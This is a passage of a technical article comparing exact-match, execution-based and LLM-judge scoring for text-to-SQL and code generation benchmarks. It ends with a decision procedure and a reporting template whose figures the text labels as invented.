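The best evidence comes from database queries, because researchers have measured the errors of both scores. The usual form of matching comes from *Spider* (2018), a dataset of questions and queries. This method splits each query into clauses and compares each clause as a set of items, so the order of the items doesn't matter. This solves the ordering problem that the flight queries posed for strict matching. The execution score compares the queries' results, as in the evaluations on geography questions.

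Papers still report both exact-match and execution accuracy. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) describes execution accuracy as typically the more faithful estimate. The error rates partly support this, but they also show that execution on a single database overestimates correctness.

#### How often matching is wrong

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) built a stronger execution test. They made about 94 slightly altered versions of each reference query, for example by changing "34 or older" to "older than 34". They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept a small set on which the altered queries gave different results from the reference. One ordinary database missed 5% of the altered queries, while the full set of random databases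 missed fewer than 1%. When Zhong and colleagues read 100 queries on which their test and set matching disagreed, the test was right every time.

When 21 systems submitted to Spider were scored both ways, set matching wrongly rejected 2.5% of the queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case. These look like shares of all queries, so dividing them by the share that didn't match gives f, the fraction of non-matching queries that were correct. One system answered 61% of the questions correctly but scored about 8 points lower on set matching, which makes its f roughly 17%. Five less accurate systems got higher set-matching scores than it did.

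#### How often execution is wrong

Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, studied newer systems, including some that prompt a general language model without training it on Spider. They counted a query as right only if it was equivalent to the reference on every database that the layout's rules allow. They also proposed a score, enhanced tree matching, which compares syntax trees after applying rewrites that those rules justify. The table shows four of the systems they studied on Spider's evaluation set. The last two columns appear to be percentages of all queries.

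| System | Training or prompting | Set match (%) | Execution (%) | Enhanced tree match (%) | Set match wrongly rejects (%) | Execution wrongly accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS | trained on Spider | 73.7 | 83.0 | 73.2 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| RASAT with PICARD | trained on Spider | 69.3 | 77.9 | 69.6 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| SuperSQL | prompted with similar Spider examples | 65.5 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
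| C3 | prompted without Spider examples | 43.9 | 79.5 | 58.5 | 17.5 | 23.0 |

For C3, the formula at the start of this section gives an f of 63%, but the wrongly rejected queries, measured at 17.5% of the total, make up only 31% of the non-matches. For CodeS, the formula gives 35% and the measured figure is 15%. In both cases, lenient execution more than doubles the estimate. Some queries counted as wrongly accepted would still work for a user whose database never contains the unusual case that separates them from the reference.

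Set matching also accepts wrong queries, between 2.8% and 6.1% of the total on Spider. The official script ignores the conditions that link two tables. It also ignores how many rows a query asks for, so a query for the two latest dates matches a query for the latest one. With this script, the share of correct queries can be lower than M.

On BIRD, a dataset of harder queries, five systems scored between 5.7% and 9.1% by set matching and between 37.4% and 52.1% by execution. Most of that gap exists because the set-matching script can't parse many BIRD queries and marks them all wrong.

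*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced BIRD's test database with a program that searches for a small database on which the generated query and the reference query give different results. The scores of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, and their ranking changed substantially.

Many of the rejected queries were not wrong, however. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. The reference query should exclude two codes for normal results, but it is miswritten and excludes only one. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to it. Klopfenstein and colleagues show one of the generated queries, which correctly excludes both codes.

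The most recent error rates, from *The Stochastic Shift* (September 2026), show the opposite pattern. The study tested queries with AI operators, which are steps where the database calls an AI model. People judged 70% to 80% of the generated queries correct. Execution-based scoring accepted only 36% of the correct queries on one database system and 25% on another, probably because two correct queries can get different answers from the AI model. The samples were small; the percentages are consistent with 9 of 25 correct queries on the first system and 3 of 12 on the second.

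### The estimates side by side

The table includes these results and the hand-checked figure for Django, which is a corrected accuracy instead of an execution score. The row for short C programs comes from *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Song and Tian, 2021), which tested whether a system could reproduce randomly generated C programs from five input-output pairs, with five more held out.

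| Task and system | How correctness was checked | M (%) | E (%) | f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django lines, Yin and Neubig | people read 100 failures | 71.6 | 72.2 | about 2 |
| Karel, imitation, small data | 6 examples | 8.93 | 12.58 | 4 |
| Karel, imitation | 6 examples | 39.94 | 71.91 | 53 |
| Karel, reward for the most probable programs | 6 examples | 8.21 | 75.72 | 74 |
| Karel, reward for groups and fewer steps | 6 examples | 32.17 | 77.12 | 66 |
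| Karel, retrained by Huang and colleagues | 100 examples | 41.16 | 48.52 | 13 |
| List programs, search stops at the first fit | 100 examples | 32.81 | 80.26 | 71 |
| List programs, search stops at the reference | 100 examples | 81.21 | 81.21 | 0 |
| Short C programs | 10 examples | near 0 | 55.2 | about 55 |
| C++ to Java, TransCoder | unit tests | 3.1 | 60.9 | 60 |
| Python to Java, TransCoder | unit tests | 0.8 | 24.7 | 24 |
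| Spider queries, CodeS | one database | 73.7 | 83.0 | 35 (15 measured) |
| Spider queries, C3 | one database | 43.9 | 79.5 | 63 (31 measured) |

The values of f differ too much for any single correction to convert an exact-match score into the share of programs that work. Django's 2% is also the only figure that comes from reading code. Readers can fail to recognize unusual programs as correct, and wrong programs can pass tests, so the true difference between Django and the other tasks is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

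### What explains the spread

The experiments test some explanations directly. When Bunel and colleagues changed the training objective but kept the task the same, f rose from 53% to 74%. When Huang and colleagues changed the stopping rule of a search, f fell from 71% to zero. Both results show that f depends on the system as well as the dataset.

The value of f also depends on how good the system is, because f is a share of the failures. On Karel, imitation with 10,000 training programs gave an f of 4%, compared with 53% for a million. The task allowed just as many alternative programs in both cases, but the weaker system wrote far more broken ones, so working alternatives made up a smaller share of its failures. A low f can therefore mean that there are few other ways to write the program, or that the system is bad at the task. On Django, a weak system is a less likely explanation because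 nearly three quarters of the outputs matched.

Longer programs should have more correct alternatives to the reference, but the evidence is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that set matching became less accurate as queries grew more complex. In the list-processing experiment, Huang and colleagues also tested programs of up to 12 statements. M was 15.72% and functional equivalence was 39.88%, so f fell to 29%. Of the programs that worked, 39% matched their references, almost the same as the 41% for four-statement programs. This comparison is also imperfect, since the system may have solved mainly the shorter programs in the longer set.

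None of these studies tests how much a looser specification raises f. Such a test would need both a detailed and a vague description of the same reference programs. Django's English descriptions follow the code almost word for word, while a Karel system has to guess a program from five pairs of grids, so looseness probably explains much of the difference between them. But the tasks also differ in language, length and training. The translation results show that a complete specification isn't enough to make matching reliable.

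Where the references come from may also matter. Randomly generated programs are clumsy, with loops and branches that do nothing useful. Chen, Song and Tian's system solved nearly half of the Karel problems with programs that had no loops or conditions, though many of the references had them. When the researchers replaced references with shorter working programs written by a trained system and trained again, the share passing all six examples rose from 86.04% to 89.28%. Django's references are lines of code that programmers wrote for use, so a good system would gain less by departing from them.

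### When exact match changes the ranking

Chen, Song and Tian list four Karel systems with both scores, measured on 2,500 test programs.

| System | Exact match (%) | Pass all six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues' system, which predicts the robot's actions first | 42.80 | 81.30 |
| LaSynth, Chen, Song and Tian's own | 41.12 | 83.68 |
| The system that runs its unfinished programs | 39.40 | 86.04 |
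| Bunel and colleagues' best | 32.17 | 77.12 |

The top three systems rank in opposite order on the two measures. The system that runs its own code leads by 4.7 points in passing programs, which is too much to be sampling error, while the 1.7-point gaps in exact match could be chance. The execution ranking might not hold under a stricter test, though. With 100 examples, Huang and colleagues found that the same system scored slightly below Bunel and colleagues', at 47.60% against 48.52%, although they had retrained both.

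The system that Bunel and colleagues rewarded for its most probable programs matched only 8.21% of the references, so more than 69% of its non-matching programs had to work for it to overtake imitation's 71.91% on execution, and 74% did. Large differences in this share, and therefore reversals, are most likely when two systems have learned in different ways. In Bunel and colleagues' full-data results, exact match agrees with execution on the order of the three systems trained on beam-search candidates, and on ranking imitation above reward with random samples. Its only errors are in comparisons between these two groups. With little training data, exact match and execution rank all five systems in the same order.

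Spider shows a similar split between systems trained on the dataset's own style and systems that only prompt a general model. SuperSQL trails RASAT with PICARD by 3.8 points on set matching but leads by 7.4 points on execution. Under enhanced tree matching, SuperSQL leads by only 0.8 points.

When exact match and execution disagree about which system is better, exact match is sometimes right. C3 also beats RASAT with PICARD in execution, 79.5% to 77.9%, but enhanced tree matching puts it 11 points behind. So execution on one database ranked the two systems incorrectly, while set matching ranked them correctly but greatly exaggerated the gap.

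The older Django systems were all trained on the same 16,000 lines to reproduce the references. Exact match probably lowers all their scores by similar small amounts, so a system that leads another by several points likely also produces more working code. A general model that has never trained on those lines is in the same position as C3 or SuperSQL, and its rank by exact match could be wrong.

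## Choosing and reporting a score today

Exact match is still a common score in 2026, mostly for tools that complete or change code inside existing projects. Whether it suits a task depends on whether the user needs one exact text or any code that behaves the same way, whether the code can be run, and how many good answers there are.

### Completing code in a project

A code completion tool reads an unfinished file and related files from the same project, then writes the missing code, often just the next line. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) uses exact match as its main score because both of its benchmarks and all the earlier systems it compares report it. *Completion by Comprehension* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also leads with exact match, reporting gains of up to 20.2%. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in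 Real-World Scenarios* (2026) reports edit similarity and a separate comparison of the names in the code alongside exact match. Comparability with earlier results is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show that the score suits the task.

Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) make a better argument for exact match in *Green AI*, which measures the accuracy and energy use of 25 models on two tasks. For next-line completion, they used exact match and edit similarity because a model that can see the project's files should follow its naming, and running the code would mean building every project. The other task had small, self-contained problems with a ready-made container, so they ran tests. The naming argument is sound for a line that calls a function defined in another file, since a wrong name breaks the line, but it's weaker for a choice between two equivalent expressions, because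 a project's conventions rarely determine which to use.

Whole functions are a harder case for exact match. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *In Line with Context*, had models write complete function bodies. They decided against pass@k because its results fluctuated between runs, as a small problem in the environment could make the same output fail a test. Exact match avoids this fluctuation, but almost no outputs pass it. On the 355 functions of the RepoExec benchmark, GPT-5 mini matched none under any of the six methods they compared. The best score was nine functions (2.54%), while the strongest rival method matched six with the same model. A three-function lead is too small to separate two methods, yet the paper's summary gives an average relative gain of 29.73% in exact match on this benchmark.

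The same study shows how much exact-match scores depend on the length of the code being matched. On a larger benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 with the team's own method exactly matched 11.56% of whole function bodies but 37.92% of their last lines.

A team can handle unstable tests by running each reference ten times, dropping the items where it ever fails, and rerunning any generated program that fails. Coding agents also make project code easier to run. Meeus and colleagues got usable results for about 90% of real functions with agents, but only 12.8% without them. At two minutes per function, RepoExec would take about 12 hours of agent time. Their agents check whether two functions behave alike, so confirming a valid alternative that behaves differently would still require a person or a test written from the specification.

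Completion studies also need to state how they trim the output, because many models keep writing after the answer. *Code2LoRA* (2026) removes the extra text before comparing. Without trimming, two baselines fall from 51.4% to 14.8% and from 47.4% to 7.5%, while the paper's own method scores the same. Trimming is fair if the real tool would also stop at that point.

### Predicting the next edit

Some code editors suggest a programmer's next change without being asked. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for this task, with 210 real changes, 30 in each of seven programming languages. The model receives the earlier edits and the current code, and predicts the code after the next edit. The team judged it infeasible to run code from so many different projects, so they scored the predictions with three kinds of match and used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini,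 as a judge.

| Model | Exact match | Right edit, extra edits allowed | Right place | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.67 | 62.38 | 76.19 | 68.57 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.67 | 68.57 | 80.00 | 65.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained for this task | 51.43 | 52.38 | 73.81 | 60.95 |

Qwen gets 10 more edits right than Gemini by exact match, but 16 fewer according to the judge. Extra edits explain much of the reversal. Allowing them adds 33 correct answers for Gemini but only two for Qwen, which was trained on examples with a single edit. Whether an extra edit is a fault depends on the product. If the editor shows one small suggestion at a time, Qwen's tendency to make only one edit is appropriate, and exact match is a fair measure of it.

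The programmer's actual edit is often one of several reasonable ones. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) reports that its system's first suggestion matched the recorded edit in 48.02% of 51,364 cases, and that one of its top ten matched in more than 57%. In the roughly 9% of cases that make up the difference, the system ranked another edit above the recorded one, and some of those higher-ranked edits may have been just as good.

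*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a sensible compromise between exact matching and scoring by a language model. People label possible suggestions in advance, and a suggestion that matches a labelled one receives its score. A language model scores everything else, using the labelled suggestions as examples. Matching handles the easy cases with little computation, and a good suggestion doesn't score zero just because nobody had listed it. The test set has three parts, called MustHave, NiceToHave and MustAvoid.

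### A company's own language

At BMW's finance division, developers describe products for each regional market in a specialised language, and a generator turns these descriptions into Java and TypeScript. In *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, Chand, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models to carry out English instructions such as adding an attribute to a product. Each model receives the whole project, typically about 200 lines in six files, and returns the updated version.

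The better model scored 0.657 on exact match, or 69 of 105 test items, and 0.986 on BLEU. BLEU is high because an instruction leaves most of the project unchanged. Before any training, and with one example in its prompt, the other model scored 0.898 on BLEU but matched only 18 items.

The generator is a natural test for this code because it either accepts the files or reports an error. It accepted 18 of 20 sampled outputs. One failure used an attribute type that doesn't exist, the other added an attribute where the rules forbid it, and each needed a one-line fix. The generator would also accept a valid file that describes the wrong product, so the 90% acceptance rate isn't a corrected accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 68% to 99%, because the sample is small.

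A stronger check would be to run the generator on all 105 outputs and compare the resulting Java and TypeScript with the code generated from the reference files. If the generated code is identical, any difference in the source files was harmless.

### Code revision and vulnerability repair

Code revision tools rewrite code in response to a reviewer's comment. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, call exact match the standard measure for these tools and list published scores from 11.14% to 43.71%. They consider it too strict, because a tool may make the requested change along with others. Their alternative, Edit Match, gives credit when the output contains every change in the reference, whatever else it changes. Suppose the reviewer asks for a check that a value isn't empty. A tool that adds the check but also removes an unrelated error handler fails exact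 match and passes Edit Match.

A program that passes Edit Match, the relaxed score, may not work, because an extra change can break the method. So the score no longer gives a minimum for the share of working programs. It also still rejects correct changes that are written differently. Pirouzkhah and colleagues therefore report how much more each tool edited than the human did.

Correct answers vary even more in vulnerability repair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, point out that `if (a > b)` and `if (b < a)` mean the same thing, but only one can match the reference fix. They dropped exact match from their main results because every model scored below 5% when tested on projects that were not in the training data. Scores in earlier work were far higher, largely because the models had trained on functions from the same projects they were tested on. Separating the projects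 cut exact match by 88% to 90% in relative terms and CodeBLEU by 21% to 30%.

Yang and colleagues chose CodeBLEU instead, which is a doubtful replacement here because they had trained their system with a reward based on BLEU, syntax-tree similarity and data flow, all of which are parts of CodeBLEU. Their system beat GPT-4o by about 34% on CodeBLEU. The gap was narrower when four experts rated 309 patches from each system and judged 58% of the trained system's patches and 50% of GPT-4o's good enough to serve as drafts. These ratings are better evidence than the CodeBLEU scores, although nobody ran the patches. The experts gave about 10% of the trained system's patches the top mark, which meant that a patch had the same logic as the reference, so exact match missed at least half of even these.

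Gruzinov and colleagues left exact match out of their comparison of scores for runnable bug fixes because it correlated only weakly with test results.

### A decision procedure

1. Ask what would go wrong if the program behaved correctly but used different text. If another program or a fixed rule requires the exact text, use **exact match alone**, and normalise only what that rule ignores. A file whose checksum another program verifies is a clear case.
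2. If behaviour is what matters, try to run the references. Take 50 items and run each reference ten times. If most pass every time, and the tests also reject deliberately broken versions, use **tests first, with exact match as a secondary figure**.
3. If few references will run, have a few programmers write code from a sample of the descriptions. If they mostly write the reference or something very close, use **exact match with an audited sample** of the failures.
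4. If the programmers rarely write the reference, exact match can't carry the result. Build tests for as many items as the budget allows, even if that is only a hundred, and report those first.

Applied to the tasks above, the procedure often gives a different answer from the one the researchers chose.

| Task | What the user needs | Can the code run? | Good answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
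| Next line in a project | the right behaviour and the project's names | with work | few | exact match with an audited sample |
| Whole function in a project | behaviour | usually, with agents or containers | many | tests first |
| Next edit | a useful suggestion | sometimes | several | exact match with an audited sample |
| BMW's product files | files that generate the right code | yes, through the generator | few | tests first |
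| Code revision | the change the reviewer asked for | sometimes | several | exact match with an audited sample |
| Vulnerability repair | the flaw closed and nothing else broken | where the project builds | many | tests first, on the items that build |

For next edits and code revision, step 3 could still change the choice. In the 2022 audit of code revision, f was 6% or 62% depending on the standard, so a team should choose its standard before it starts reading.

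Exact match remains useful during development, even when the final result comes from tests, because it takes almost no compute. *SWE-Edit* (2026) used normalised exact match and a GPT-4.1 grader on 500 edits to compare models quickly, and then ran tests for its main results. The quick scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the test results, but with only four models the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to nearly 1, so the shortcut is promising but unproven.

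### Language models as judges

When code can't run and there are too many outputs to read, researchers increasingly ask a language model whether each one is right. Lu and colleagues did this for next edits. As evidence that the judge agrees with people, they report that its scores rise and fall with the match-based scores. This is weak support, because the judge is meant to catch what matching misses. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) also uses a model, instructed to grade strictly, to score predictions of how programmers will change AI-written code.

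The best measurements of agreement come from code that can run. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score completions for relevance and helpfulness. Three people also scored 450 of the completions, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with Gemini's, with large disagreements in 11% of cases. But ranking the models by Gemini's scores gave a very different order from ranking them by test results.

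| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Judge's score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 6.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8 | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1 | 9.22 |

The judge could agree well with people about helpfulness and still be a poor guide to correctness, because neither was checking whether the code worked. An agreement figure applies only to the question that the judge and the people answered. In *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), a judge agreed with senior Python developers 98% of the time about whether a completion had followed an instruction. Unit tests had already established that the code worked.

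Scores on general tests of judging aren't a reliable guide either. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that these scores correlate only weakly with how well a judge predicts programmers' preferences between completions or edits. The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Meeus and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified between 37% and 68% of the equivalent functions, depending on the prompt.

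Raw agreement can be misleading when correct non-matches are rare. If 5 of 100 failures are correct, a judge that rejects everything agrees with a careful reader 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.95 and κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends making a measure of this kind the headline figure, which is sound advice even though the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 80% to 85% raw agreement can mean a κ near 0.48, but its stated chance level of one third would put κ between 0.70 and 0.78.

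A judge with known error rates can still help to estimate f. If it accepts a share q of the non-matches, catches a share t of the correct ones and wrongly accepts a share a of the wrong ones, then

$$f = \frac{q - a}{t - a}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 9% of the non-matches, including 1% of the wrong programs (a). If it accepts 68% of the correct ones (t), then the share of non-matches that are correct (f) is about 12%. If it accepts only 37%, f is about 22%. The team therefore has to measure t and a on its own items. When f is low, a hand-read sample contains too few correct programs to measure t, so it helps to add programs known to be correct, such as references that a programmer has rewritten in another style.

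### A reporting template

The benchmark and all numbers in the report below are invented. The task in each of the 1,000 items is to write one Python statement from an English description and the surrounding file. Only some of the items can run, so the main result is exact match with an audited sample.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 statements from 40 projects |
| Answers | one per item, chosen without access to the reference or the tests |
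| Normalisation | cut after the first complete statement; parse both programs and print them in one layout; no renaming. On raw text, 582 items match |
| Exact match, M | 640 of 1,000, or 64.0% (95% interval 61.0% to 67.0%). Three runs gave 631, 640 and 646; all other entries use the middle run |
| Audit of non-matches | two people read 120 of the 360, chosen at random: 5 equivalent, 13 valid alternatives, 94 wrong, 5 faulty items, 3 undecided |
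| Agreement between readers | κ = 0.78 before discussion |
| Audited f | 18 of 120, or 15.0% (95% interval 9.1% to 22.7%) |
| Audit of matches | 100 read, none broken, so g is probably below 3% |
| Corrected accuracy | 69.4% (67.3% to 72.2%, allowing only for the uncertainty in f). With g at 3% it would be 67.5% |
| Tests | 380 items have references that passed ten runs out of ten. On these, 247 outputs matched (65.0%) and 270 passed (71.1%, 95% interval 66.5% to 75.6%). All 247 matches passed, and so did 23 of the 133 non-matches (17%) |
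| Model judge | none |
| Exposure to training | 700 items were public before the model's training data ends: 476 matched (68.0%). Programmers wrote the other 300 later: 164 matched (54.7%) |
| Released files | all outputs, the scoring script and the readers' labels |

The tests and the readers give similar values of f, 17% and 15%, which makes both more believable. The exposure row matters most to anyone who plans to use the system on new code. The gap between older and newer items is 13.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 20, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model may have memorised some of the older items, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, 54.7% is the safer starting point for new code, and the auditors should measure f separately on the 136 newer non-matches before correcting that figure.
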